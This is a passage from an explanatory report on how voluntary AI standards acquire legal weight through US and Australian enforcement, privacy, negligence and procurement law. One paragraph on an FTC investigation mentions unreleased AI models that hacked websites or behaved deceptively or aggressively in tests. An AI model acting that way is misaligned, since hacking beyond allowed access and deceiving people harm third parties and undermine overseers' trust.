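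The claims that survived concerned what SolarWinds said about access controls and passwords in its Security Statement. The company had written the page largely for customers, but investors could read it too, and the judge held that it was part of the information available to them. At that stage he was deciding only whether the SEC's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, not whether the statements were false.

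The SEC's position weakened in 2025, when it accepted in a joint statement of undisputed facts that SolarWinds had done many of the things it claimed to do, including using the NIST framework. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The notice of dismissal, the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion. No court ruled on whether the website was misleading.

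The case is often cited as a warning to be careful with public claims about standards, and the ruling on passwords supports that. But it does little to show that naming a NIST framework is itself dangerous, because a company can use the framework, score badly against it, and still truthfully say that it used it. The SEC's case was able to continue because of the specific sentences. The same would probably hold for the AI Risk Management Framework, under which a company sets its own tolerance for risk. It would be hard to prove "We use the NIST framework" false, but a single untested model could disprove a specific claim such as "we test every model for bias before release."

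### What the FTC's AI cases have been about

So far, nearly all of the FTC's cases about AI marketing have concerned claims about what a product could do or how much its buyers would earn, and none seems to have concerned a claim to follow an AI standard. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) and *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (DLA Piper, 2026) cover most of the recent cases.

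| Case | What the company told customers | What the FTC alleged | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% on general content | No claims of effectiveness without reliable evidence | FTC |
| Growth Cave | Its software would automate nearly 100% of setting up and running an online course | Users had to upload adverts, set appointments and enter messages by hand | Proposed ban on misrepresenting what AI does for a product | DLA Piper |
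| Air AI | Buyers were likely to earn substantial income | The company had no adequate support for the claim | Proposed order with an $18 million judgment | DiResta |
| FBA Machine | AI-powered online shops would bring guaranteed income | Buyers lost more than $15 million | Proposed ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended | DiResta |
| "Active Listening" | AI targeted adverts using conversations that people had agreed to share | The service resold email lists and used no voice data | Three companies to pay $930,000 in total | DiResta |

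The FTC's order against Workado shows what such an order can require. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final version to 28 August 2025. The company must keep evidence for any claim that its detector works, and the FTC announced that it must also email eligible customers about the settlement and submit four yearly compliance reports. Workado may keep selling the same detector without making it more accurate, and a company that could not support its claims could comply by no longer making them.

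Evolv sells AI-powered scanners meant to detect weapons as people walk through. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons. According to the FTC, the scanners were in more than 800 American schools. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When school officials made the system more sensitive, its false alarm rate rose to 50%.

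A second count concerned Evolv's claim to customers that a "fully independent" centre for sports security had validated its scanners. According to Ferguson's description of the complaint, Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the test report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. This is the nearest an FTC case on AI has come to a false claim of certification. A company that chose what an ISO auditor could examine and then advertised the certificate as proof of a safe product might face a similar complaint.

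The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its tests or their results. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, most of which ran for several years. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, supported this requirement but thought it was at the outer limit of the agency's power under section 13(b). Losing customers may hurt a company that relies on long contracts more than a modest fine would.

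### The limits the FTC has set itself

On 22 December 2025, the FTC also set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, among other things. The agency had alleged in 2024 that the tool gave users the means to deceive people, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering the review service. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency concluded that the alleged facts had never amounted to a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation, contrary to the White House's AI Action Plan.

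Nobody had accused Rytr of lying about its product. The agency's present position is roughly that a company may sell an AI tool that others could misuse, provided it doesn't deceive people about the tool. That makes honest description more important relative to safe design. This helps voluntary standards somewhat, because the agency can still act against companies that falsely claim to follow them. But a company that ignores a standard and makes no claims about following it faces less risk of enforcement than it did in 2024.

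In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader view of what counts as deception in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July. According to Reed Smith (2026), the agency reasons that AI companies market their systems as serving users' goals, so users reasonably expect outputs meant to be true and accurate. A company that steers outputs towards some other objective without telling users would be likely to deceive them. It could avoid this by disclosing the objective clearly and repeatedly. DiResta adds that a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

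Under this theory, a company can mislead people about its AI without making a specific promise. The theory could also cause problems for companies that follow a voluntary standard. The Australian and NIST documents both list fairness as an aim, but if a developer adjusts a model to reduce biased output, the FTC might treat the adjustment as hidden steering unless the developer discloses it. The agency raised a similar possibility when it cited Colorado's AI law, which makes companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, as an example of a state law that might push companies into deception. A developer could then need to describe its fairness work publicly to comply with the law, and would be answerable for the accuracy of that description.

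### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, over potential consumer protection violations. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation began that summer and that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas two weeks after Walker's report. The investigation follows a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in tests.

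The FTC's demands to AI companies run to more than 50 pages each, a person familiar with them told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. They cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination makes sense for a deception case, in which a lawyer needs incident reports to show what happened inside the company and marketing to show that it told the public something different. The FTC also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

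The agency has not accused either company of a violation. The incidents alone would not prove deception, because a company can have a serious accident without having promised that none would happen. The agency could also argue that a practice was unfair, which doesn't require a false statement, but after Rytr it seems less likely to lead with a theory about dangerous tools. If it finds a misleading statement, the statement may well be about the companies' own published safety policies rather than a NIST or ISO document. Some newer statutes directly prohibit false statements about such policies.

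States are using similar laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. As in Evolv, the claim concerns a product's safety, not adherence to a standard.

### Australian cases and the size of the penalty

Australia has fewer precedents on AI, though the ACCC has brought cases about automated systems. Trivago, a hotel-booking site, told users that it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its ranking algorithm gave weight to how much each booking site paid. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft, alleging that the company hid from subscribers the option of keeping their old plan when it added its Copilot AI assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. Neither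 case involved a claim to follow a standard, and no Australian case appears to have done so yet.

The possible penalties are nevertheless large, and they rose on 28 March 2026. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions*, the maximum for a company is now the greatest of the following:

- A$100 million;
- three times the benefit the company obtained from the breach, if the court can work that out;
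- 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, if the court cannot work out the benefit.

Ashurst confirms that the breaches covered by the new maximum penalty include false or misleading representations. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) add that only Australian turnover counts and that the new maximum doesn't apply to earlier breaches.

If the company with the untested hiring tool had an adjusted turnover of A$400 million over the twelve months its false claim stayed online, all after 28 March 2026, the court would first try to work out how much the company gained from the claim. This would be difficult, because the price, the features or the sales team may have persuaded customers to buy the tool. If the court couldn't separate the claim's effect from these, the maximum penalty would be 30% of A$400 million, or A$120 million, because that is more than A$100 million.

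If the court found that the claim had brought in A$5 million, three times the benefit would be only A$15 million, so the maximum would be A$100 million. The company would therefore lower its maximum by A$20 million if it could prove that the benefit was small. A proven benefit of A$50 million would raise the maximum to A$150 million. The A$120 million figure would have been the same under the old A$50 million minimum, so the 2026 change affects this company only if the court can calculate the benefit and finds it to be small.

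These are the maximum penalties for a single contravention, and courts reserve them for the worst cases. A judge would consider how long the claim ran, whether managers knew it was false, and how many customers it reached. The total could still exceed the maximum for one contravention, since the court may treat separate statements as separate contraventions. It is impossible to forecast the penalty accurately without a decided case on a similar claim, but even a small fraction of A$120 million would far exceed the cost of testing a hiring tool.

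### Does the law reward silence?

A company can avoid liability for false claims by promising nothing, so higher penalties give a cautious lawyer more reason to advise making no claim at all, or writing only that the company is "guided by" a standard. The SolarWinds ruling adds to this incentive because it left the company open to liability for its detailed page about passwords but not for its vague boasts.

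The risk is greatest for an ambitious standard, such as Australia's 2024 standard with its ten guardrails. As a hypothetical example, if a conscientious company had a 95% chance of meeting each guardrail at any given time, and lapses in one didn't affect the others, its chance of meeting all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10). Its claim to follow the whole standard would then be untrue about 40% of the time. A careful firm could therefore find the full claim too risky. A narrower claim, such as that it tests its hiring tool every quarter, would be safer and more useful to a customer.

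Staying silent about standards also has drawbacks. Throughout the Safe Harbor years, companies kept falsely claiming membership even as the FTC sued others for doing so. Some were probably careless about renewals, but businesses put badges on their websites because they expect customers to value them. Investors also want information, and sometimes the law requires it. Tannenbaum and Rudawski point out that since December 2023 the SEC has required public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. That rule concerns cybersecurity, not AI standards, though a company whose main risk comes from AI may find the two hard to separate.

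A supplier that makes no public claims about standards may still have to answer a large buyer's questionnaire about which ones it follows. Under section 18, a false answer in a private business email can be as misleading as a false advertisement. False answers to government buyers bring further consequences. Not mentioning a fact can also mislead if the other party would reasonably expect to be told. A company cannot adopt the Australian guidance without disclosing anything, since the guidance includes telling users when they are dealing with AI and sharing information with other firms.

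The law may also make the remaining claims more believable. A company that says it tests its systems risks a penalty if it doesn't, but faces little risk if it does. If enough dishonest companies stop making the claim, buyers learn more from hearing it. This depends on dishonest companies having a fair chance of getting caught. The FTC could identify lapsed Safe Harbor members from a public list, but the problems at Evolv came to wide attention only after a stabbing, and those at SolarWinds only after a major hack. Without some outside check, a dishonest company may reasonably decide to risk making the claim.

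Many security officers feared that the SolarWinds case would discourage their teams from looking for weaknesses, since an internal report of a flaw could become evidence that a public statement was false. Similarly, a company that has publicly promised to control bias in its AI systems might avoid measuring it too closely. Courts can reduce this effect by reading statements sensibly, for example by treating "we test for bias" as a claim that the company runs tests, not that it never finds bias.

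Most demand for statements also comes from people with bargaining power. An employer choosing a hiring tool can insist on knowing how the supplier tested it. Applicants the tool rejects have bought nothing and may not know it exists, so the supplier has no commercial reason to promise them anything.

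## Reasonable steps and reasonable care in privacy and negligence law

The maker of a hiring tool usually promises nothing to the applicants the tool rejects, but it may still owe them open-ended legal duties, such as a duty to take "reasonable steps" or "reasonable care". A voluntary standard can help a court or regulator decide what such a duty required.

The argument for using a standard this way has three premises, and each is open to an objection:

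1. *The law requires an organisation to do what a reasonable one would have done in its place.* This holds only where a duty exists at all. Privacy law protects personal information, and negligence law mainly protects people from injury and damage to property. Neither generally requires a company to consult community groups about its AI, however sensible that would be.
2. *A respected standard is evidence of what a reasonable organisation does.* A standard may instead describe what its authors hope firms will do. A company without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for instance, is behaving like nearly everybody else. A standard can also be too lenient, especially if the firms that must live with it helped to write it.
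3. *Departing from the standard is therefore evidence of breach.* The company may have used a different method that worked as well, or the step it skipped may have had nothing to do with the harm. A missing AI register does not injure anyone by itself.

A court could accept all three premises and still find for the company, because the argument provides evidence of a breach, not proof. The weight of that evidence depends on the area of law.

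### "Reasonable steps" under the Privacy Act

The Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) in Australia's Privacy Act 1988 bind federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. Many of the small firms that the government's AI guidance is meant to help therefore have no duties under them. APP 1.2 requires reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance with the other principles. APP 11 requires reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. Since 2024 the Act has specified that those steps include "technical and organisational measures", but that phrase adds little detail.

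The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, publishes guidance on how it interprets these words. The law firm HSF Kramer lists two OAIC guides on AI, one for businesses that use commercially available AI products and one for developers that train generative models on personal information. In the first, the OAIC recommends against putting personal information into public chatbots. A firm can lawfully depart from this advice, but few lawyers would be comfortable telling a client to do so. Months before the OAIC published its guidance on automated decisions, Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) advised organisations to build that guidance into their compliance programmes as soon as it came out.

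The Commissioner has also gone to court. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million after a data breach, the first civil penalty under the Act. A$4.2 million of this was for failing to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. The Commissioner sued the health insurer Medibank in June 2024 and the telecoms company Optus in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *Data privacy and information security*, the outline of the Medibank case is a useful guide to what the Commissioner regards as minimum standards, and the Optus case will not be heard until 2027.

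All three cases arose from conventional data breaches and concern ordinary security measures, such as whether Medibank should have required a second proof of identity from staff logging in remotely. Older cybersecurity standards and the OAIC's guidance cover such measures in more detail than any AI standard. An AI standard would probably be most useful to a court on questions those documents leave open, for instance how thoroughly a company should test whether its chatbot can repeat customers' details from its training data.

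### Bunnings and the missing risk assessment

The best Australian example of a tribunal deciding what "reasonable steps" means for a risky technology is the case of Bunnings, a hardware chain. Between 2018 and 2021, Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores. Cameras captured the face of each person who entered, and software compared it with a list of people whom Bunnings linked to theft or violence. If there was no match, the system kept the data for only milliseconds.

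In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the findings: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, relevant staff lacked training, Bunnings had no clear policy on managing the information, and the facial recognition system went beyond the minimum reasonably needed to deal with crime. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can decide such matters afresh, to overturn the decision.

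The Tribunal ruled partly for each side on 4 February 2026. Bunnings won on APP 3.3, which normally requires consent before an organisation collects sensitive information such as a face scan. The Tribunal accepted that exemptions applied for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers. It considered whether the technology was suitable and effective, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. According to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the Tribunal gave weight to the layout of the stores, the violence of repeat offenders, and the fact that much of the stock, such as axes and drills, could be used as weapons. The limits Bunnings placed on the data also helped its case.

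Bunnings lost on notice to customers and on governance. According to the OAIC, the Tribunal held that APP 1.2 required Bunnings to complete a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the facial recognition system's risks, including privacy risks. Reasonable steps had to be more systematic than "random enquiries and actions", a phrase quoted in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026).

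A documented risk assessment is also one of the main recommendations in Australia's voluntary AI guidance. The Tribunal derived the requirement from the general words of the Privacy Act. Nothing suggests that it relied on the guidance, and Bunnings had stopped using the system three years before Australia published an AI standard. A retailer that now installs facial recognition without first doing this assessment would be in a weak position because of the ruling rather than the guidance.

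The ruling also shows that a company can reach an acceptable result without following a sound process. Bunnings broke the law by failing to write an assessment, but the Tribunal allowed the face scanning itself. If Bunnings had written one in 2018, it might well have installed the same cameras. But it would have had to explain why less intrusive measures would not work, and other people could then have challenged its reasons. Neither the Commissioner nor the Tribunal could fine Bunnings for the omission in these proceedings.

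The Commissioner did not appeal, but described the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light" for biometric technology. The Commissioner also promised that new guidance would tell retailers to carry out a risk assessment specific to their own circumstances. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* announced the revision. A regulator's guidance can therefore shape how firms interpret an open-ended duty, but the regulator has to rewrite it if a tribunal interprets the duty differently.

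Parliament may soon consider a much broader duty. In September 2026, LawFuel's *Australia Law* (2026) reported that the government had drafted a further privacy bill requiring any collection, use or disclosure of personal information to be "fair and reasonable". Under that test, a company could follow a sound procedure and still break the law because the result was unfair. The outcome would therefore matter more than it did under APP 1.2 in Bunnings, though the draft could change before Parliament votes on it.

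### Automated decisions from 10 December 2026

A new duty under APP 1 starts on 10 December 2026, and it is more specific than "reasonable steps". It applies to an organisation when all of the following are true, as OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out:

- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
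- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information such programs use, and which kinds of decisions they make alone or help a person make. The duty covers decisions made from that date, even if the organisation installed the program before then.

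"Computer program" is a broad term that can include a spreadsheet with automated formulas under the OAIC's September 2026 guidance, according to the law firm HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The duty may still apply to a system even if a human signs off on the result. If a hiring tool ranks applicants and a manager usually follows the ranking, the employer probably has to disclose this. The employer does not have to reveal source code or exactly how the algorithm works.

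Australia's 2024 AI standard had one guardrail about telling people when AI makes a decision and another about letting them challenge it. The new duty covers only a small part of this. A rejected applicant could learn from the employer's privacy policy that software helps to shortlist candidates, but the employer need not tell the applicant that it used software in their case, explain the rejection or have a person review it. The OAIC describes the duty as less onerous than a Western Australian law. Since 1 July 2026, that law has required the bodies it regulates to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for human intervention.

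The duty is easy to enforce, however, because anyone can read a privacy policy. An investigator needs internal records to judge whether a company took reasonable steps, but can see on its website that a required paragraph is missing. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, notes that an incomplete policy can cost up to A$66,000 through an infringement notice, even without a complaint or harm. In 2026 the OAIC reviewed the policies of about 60 businesses, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and found problems in a significant proportion of them. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under these powers (the headline of OAIC (2026) does not give the amounts). Those notices cannot have concerned the new duty, which had not yet taken effect.

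Experience with government agencies suggests that such checks will be necessary. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions and are required by freedom of information law to publish how they work. Only 17% disclosed that they used automation. The OAIC could not tell whether another 74% used it, so the true rate of non-disclosure is unknown.

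### Two tugboats without radios

Negligence law covers harm that has nothing to do with personal information. An injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* points out that using AI does not change these elements. A court looks at how people used the system and who had the authority to decide. Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty to keep* reports that many US courts have recently applied negligence to claims about apps and algorithms, although the law here is still unsettled.

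Courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The classic American case on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Forecasters had broadcast a warning by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and the court accepted that a master who heard the warning would have taken shelter. The tug owner argued that it had done what other owners did.

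Two courts held the owner responsible, for different reasons. The trial judge found that carrying radios was almost universal among tugs, so the owner had fallen below its industry's custom. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand thought that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, but he still held the owner liable. He wrote that a "whole calling" may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

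Hand later put that comparison into a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic literally, but the factors recur. The Civil Liability Act in New South Wales, for example, directs courts to consider the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of avoiding it, and the social value of the activity.

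Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an AI developer cannot excuse a missing safety test by showing that its competitors also skip it. It also cannot rely on an industry-wide standard if a cheap and obvious further precaution would have prevented the injury, which is a problem for companies that adopt a standard mainly for legal protection.

### Playgrounds, minivans and punitive damages

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, has collected more recent cases. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), in which a child was injured on a school playground. The South Carolina court described industry standards and customs as "often highly probative" of the standard of care. The safety guidelines in that case were voluntary, so they closely parallel an AI standard that a company never agreed to follow. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean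 Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida also allowed advisory guidelines as evidence of the care required, but said they were not conclusive.

In product liability, unlike negligence, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means that the injured person need not prove carelessness. Most American courts still consider industry standards when they decide whether a product was defective or came with adequate warnings, but a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a Pennsylvania court did not let a manufacturer use its compliance with industry standards as a defence. The reasoning is roughly that the trial concerns the product, and a manufacturer's good practice doesn't make a dangerous product safe. Fryc expects courts to treat harmful AI as a defective product, and people suing chatbot companies have taken that approach. If courts agree, a standard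 for an organisation's processes may be less useful as a defence than it would be in a negligence case.

Courts can also award punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct on top of compensating the victim. Following industry standards usually helps a defendant to show good faith, but Fryc lists three cases as exceptions:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had resisted a safer design because of its cost. A Georgia court thought that punitive damages were possible, though it set the jury's verdict aside on other grounds.
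- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan seat collapsed backwards in a collision and killed a baby. The company had followed industry standards, but it knew of the remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned buyers. Tennessee's highest court upheld punitive damages of about $13 million.
- In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer had knowingly endangered people.

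In each of these cases, what the company knew mattered more than whether it met the standard. This could count against AI companies that follow a voluntary standard, because their own risk records would show what they knew.

A company's own promises can also count against it. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the care it owed. The firm advises companies to keep such policies, but to make them realistic and follow them. Courts do not have to treat a company's policy as the standard of reasonable care, since a company whose policy goes beyond what the law requires is not negligent merely because it fails to meet that policy.

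### Has any court relied on an AI standard?

Fryc writes that courts "are already using" frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define the standard of care. The cases Fryc cites do not support this. The ones on industry standards date from 1994 to 2021 and concern things like playgrounds, vehicles and tyres. The only AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a chatbot and is cited only as an example of plaintiffs treating AI as a defective product. Kierans and colleagues also say they "establish" that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law, but they argue from general principles and the tugboat case.

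No published ruling appears to have relied on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI standard to decide what reasonable care required. It is plausible that courts will do so, because judges have admitted voluntary guidelines as evidence for decades and nothing about AI obviously calls for a different rule. The lack of rulings is weak evidence against this prediction, since the standards are only a few years old and many lawsuits settle before a court has to decide what a careful company would have done.

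It is harder to say how much an AI standard would influence a jury. A playground guideline can specify how deep the soft surface under a climbing frame should be, which anyone can check with a ruler. Under the NIST framework, a company sets its own tolerance for risk. Expert witnesses for both sides could therefore rely on the same framework, one saying that the company followed it by choosing a limit and the other that a careful company would have chosen a stricter one. The framework would help structure the argument, but the jury would still have to decide whether the limit was strict enough.

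### Directors and employers

Australian company law also requires directors to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. HSF Kramer notes that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, has emphasised that this duty applies to how directors' companies use AI. A director could point to a recognised AI standard as evidence that the board took the risk seriously. But directors owe this duty to the company, so a customer injured by the company's AI system cannot normally sue them for breaching it.

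Financial firms must also have adequate systems for managing risk. In 2022 the Federal Court declared that RI Advice, a financial advice business, had failed to manage cyber risk adequately. The judge measured adequacy by what experts in the field would expect, not by what the public would. If a court took the same approach to AI, experts could cite a voluntary standard in evidence as part of their field's accepted knowledge.

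New South Wales went further for workers in February 2026, when it passed a law requiring businesses to ensure that algorithms, AI and other "digital work systems" do not compromise workers' health and safety. As elsewhere in workplace safety law, the duty extends only to what is reasonably practicable. A warehouse that uses software to set the pace of work might use an AI standard to help show that it did what was practicable, though a low injury rate would be more persuasive.

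### A careful process and a harmful system

Lawyers sometimes say that a standard "sets the standard of care", which can mean that a court treats the standard as a minimum, a maximum, or one piece of evidence.

| Effect | If the company followed the standard | If the company ignored it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | It may still be liable for not doing more | It breached its duty | The documented risk assessment in Bunnings |
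| Maximum | It is not liable | It may still show that another method was reasonable | Rules that protect professionals who follow accepted practice |
| Evidence | This counts in its favour | This counts against it | The playground guidelines in *Elledge* |

Suppose a company sells software that reads medical scans and tells hospitals which patients need urgent follow-up. It follows all six of Australia's voluntary practices. Its acceptance criterion is to catch at least 90% of urgent cases. In testing, the software catches 93% overall, but only 78% among patients under 40. The company records the gap and writes that few younger patients have urgent conditions, and an accountable manager approves the release. The software then fails to flag a 35-year-old woman's tumour, and the delay seriously harms her.

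If the standard were a minimum, the court would also ask what the company should have done beyond following it. Perhaps the company could have made the software more sensitive for younger patients. This would have cost A$200,000 a year in extra reviews by doctors and prevented three serious delays a year, each causing an average of A$400,000 of harm. Because the precaution would have prevented A$1.2 million of harm a year, far more than it cost, the company would probably lose.

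If the standard were a maximum, the patient would lose regardless of those figures. This would be strange, because the company itself chose the 90% criterion and decided to apply it only to the overall figure. A competitor that required 90% for every age group would have followed the same standard and received the same protection. A maximum makes more sense for a standard that includes a performance level, because someone other than the defendant has then decided what level of safety is enough.

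Ordinary negligence law treats the standard as evidence, which here could both help and hurt the company. The company could show that it tested the software, assigned responsibility and did not hide the result, which would help it resist punitive damages. But its test report would also prove that it knew about the 78% figure. That would make its position similar to the carmaker's in *Flax*, particularly if it never told the hospitals. The company would probably have to compensate the patient, and there would be a real dispute over whether it should also pay punitive damages.

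In New South Wales, a professional is not negligent if they acted in a way that peers in Australia widely accept as competent practice, unless the court considers their peers' opinion irrational. A radiologist who relied on the software might benefit from this rule. It is much less clear whether a software developer counts as a professional under it, or whether AI developers have any widely accepted practice yet. Some American legislatures have created or proposed separate defences for companies that follow a named AI standard.

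The case for giving a process standard some weight is clearest when a company never tests at all. The company could truthfully say that it did not know about the problem with younger patients, and the patient would have trouble showing that it had ignored a danger. If the court accepts a widely recognised standard as evidence that careful developers test their systems before release, the failure to test counts against the company. The patient would still have to prove that a proper test would have revealed the problem and that the company would have acted on it, but the company could no longer rely on its ignorance as a complete answer to the claim.

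## Standards written into government and private contracts

The patient whose tumour the scan-reading software missed has no contract with the developer, but the hospital does. The hospital could have required the developer to promise that the software would catch 90% of urgent cases in every age group. If the developer broke that promise, the hospital would not need to argue about what a reasonable developer would do, because the contract would already define the developer's obligation.

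A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by requiring it in a contract. Once the supplier signs, it must follow the standard just as it must honor the agreed price.

### From tender to termination

An Australian agency buying software to sort grant applications can apply a standard at several points in the purchase. It can reject any bidder that lacks, for instance, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but so few firms hold one that the agency might receive only one bid or none.

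The buyer could award points instead. For example, it might give up to 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for AI governance. The price score is the lowest bid divided by the bidder's own bid, multiplied by 60. Suppose two bidders each score 25 for quality. The first holds a certificate, earns all 10 governance points and bids A$1.1 million. The second has only a written policy, earns 4 governance points and bids A$1 million. The first wins by 89.5 points to 89. The scores would have tied if it had bid about A$1.11 million, so the certificate let it charge up to about 11% more than its rival on this one sale.

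A high score for following a standard does not oblige the winning supplier to keep following it, so the agency also needs a contract clause that does. The supplier's obligations depend on the clause's wording. A supplier that promises to "maintain certification" has to keep paying an auditor, one that promises to "comply" can offer its own records as proof, and one that promises to "align" commits to very little. If the clause names a specific edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a later revision won't change what the supplier owes unless the contract provides for that.

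The agency then needs a way to check whether the supplier is keeping its promise, usually a right to inspect records, and a remedy if it isn't. Ordinary contract damages only compensate the buyer for its loss. If the supplier skips its tests for a year and nothing goes wrong, a court may find almost no loss to compensate. A right to withhold payment, demand repairs or end the contract is more useful in that case.

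A standard written into a contract gains only limited legal force. If an agency's software wrongly rejects a grant applicant, the applicant generally cannot sue on the clause, because only the agency and the supplier are parties to the contract. The supplier owes nothing under the clause to its other customers. When the contract ends, the supplier may stop following the standard, except for any duties the parties agreed would continue, such as keeping data confidential.

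### Australia's model clauses

The Australian government's updated rules for its own use of AI took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology policy for the public service. APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* lists the main duties. Each agency must publish a statement about its use of AI and review it every year, decide on a strategy for adopting AI, and name the officials accountable for carrying out the policy. Every use of AI within the policy's scope also needs an accountable owner.

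These duties bind agencies, not the firms that sell to them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which issued the six voluntary practices, declares in its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* that its own use of AI aligns with them. That promise also binds the department and not its suppliers. A supplier takes on such duties only if it signs a contract containing them.

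The Digital Transformation Agency has therefore drafted model clauses for buying AI. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* dates version 2.0 to 17 March 2025. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that agencies can use the clauses in contracts with members of the government's main panel of technology suppliers, or adapt them for other agreements. The Digital Transformation Agency also offers a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, for AI supplied over the internet.

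The template covers much of the same ground as the 2024 guardrails, often in stricter words:

| Subject | What an organisation does under the 2024 guardrails | What a supplier owes under the contract template |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Writes acceptance criteria, tests against them before release, then monitors | Tests and monitors under the government's AI Technical Standard and best industry practice; an optional clause lets the agency end the contract if the system fails its acceptance criteria |
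| Human control | Keeps a human able to step in | Builds in a "circuit breaker" with which the agency can stop the system immediately |
| Fairness and harm | Assesses and reduces risks, and consults affected people with attention to fairness | Ensures that the system does not unlawfully discriminate and "does not cause harm to any person" |
| Records | Keeps records that an outsider could check | Makes the system log its decisions automatically, and gives the agency access to the logs at all times |
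| Complaints | Gives affected people a way to challenge how it uses AI | No separate clause |

The largest difference is in the row on harm. A company that assessed its risks, tested carefully and kept good records would satisfy the guardrails even if its system later injured someone, but under the template it would have broken its contract unless the agency had caused the problem. Some contracts probably contain a softer version, because suppliers have reason to resist such a broad promise and agencies may tailor the clauses to each purchase.

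The template offers people outside the contract less than the guardrails do. It has no clause on complaints from the public or on consulting affected communities, presumably because the agency, not the supplier, deals with the public. An agency that wants the supplier's help with either has to add a clause requiring it.

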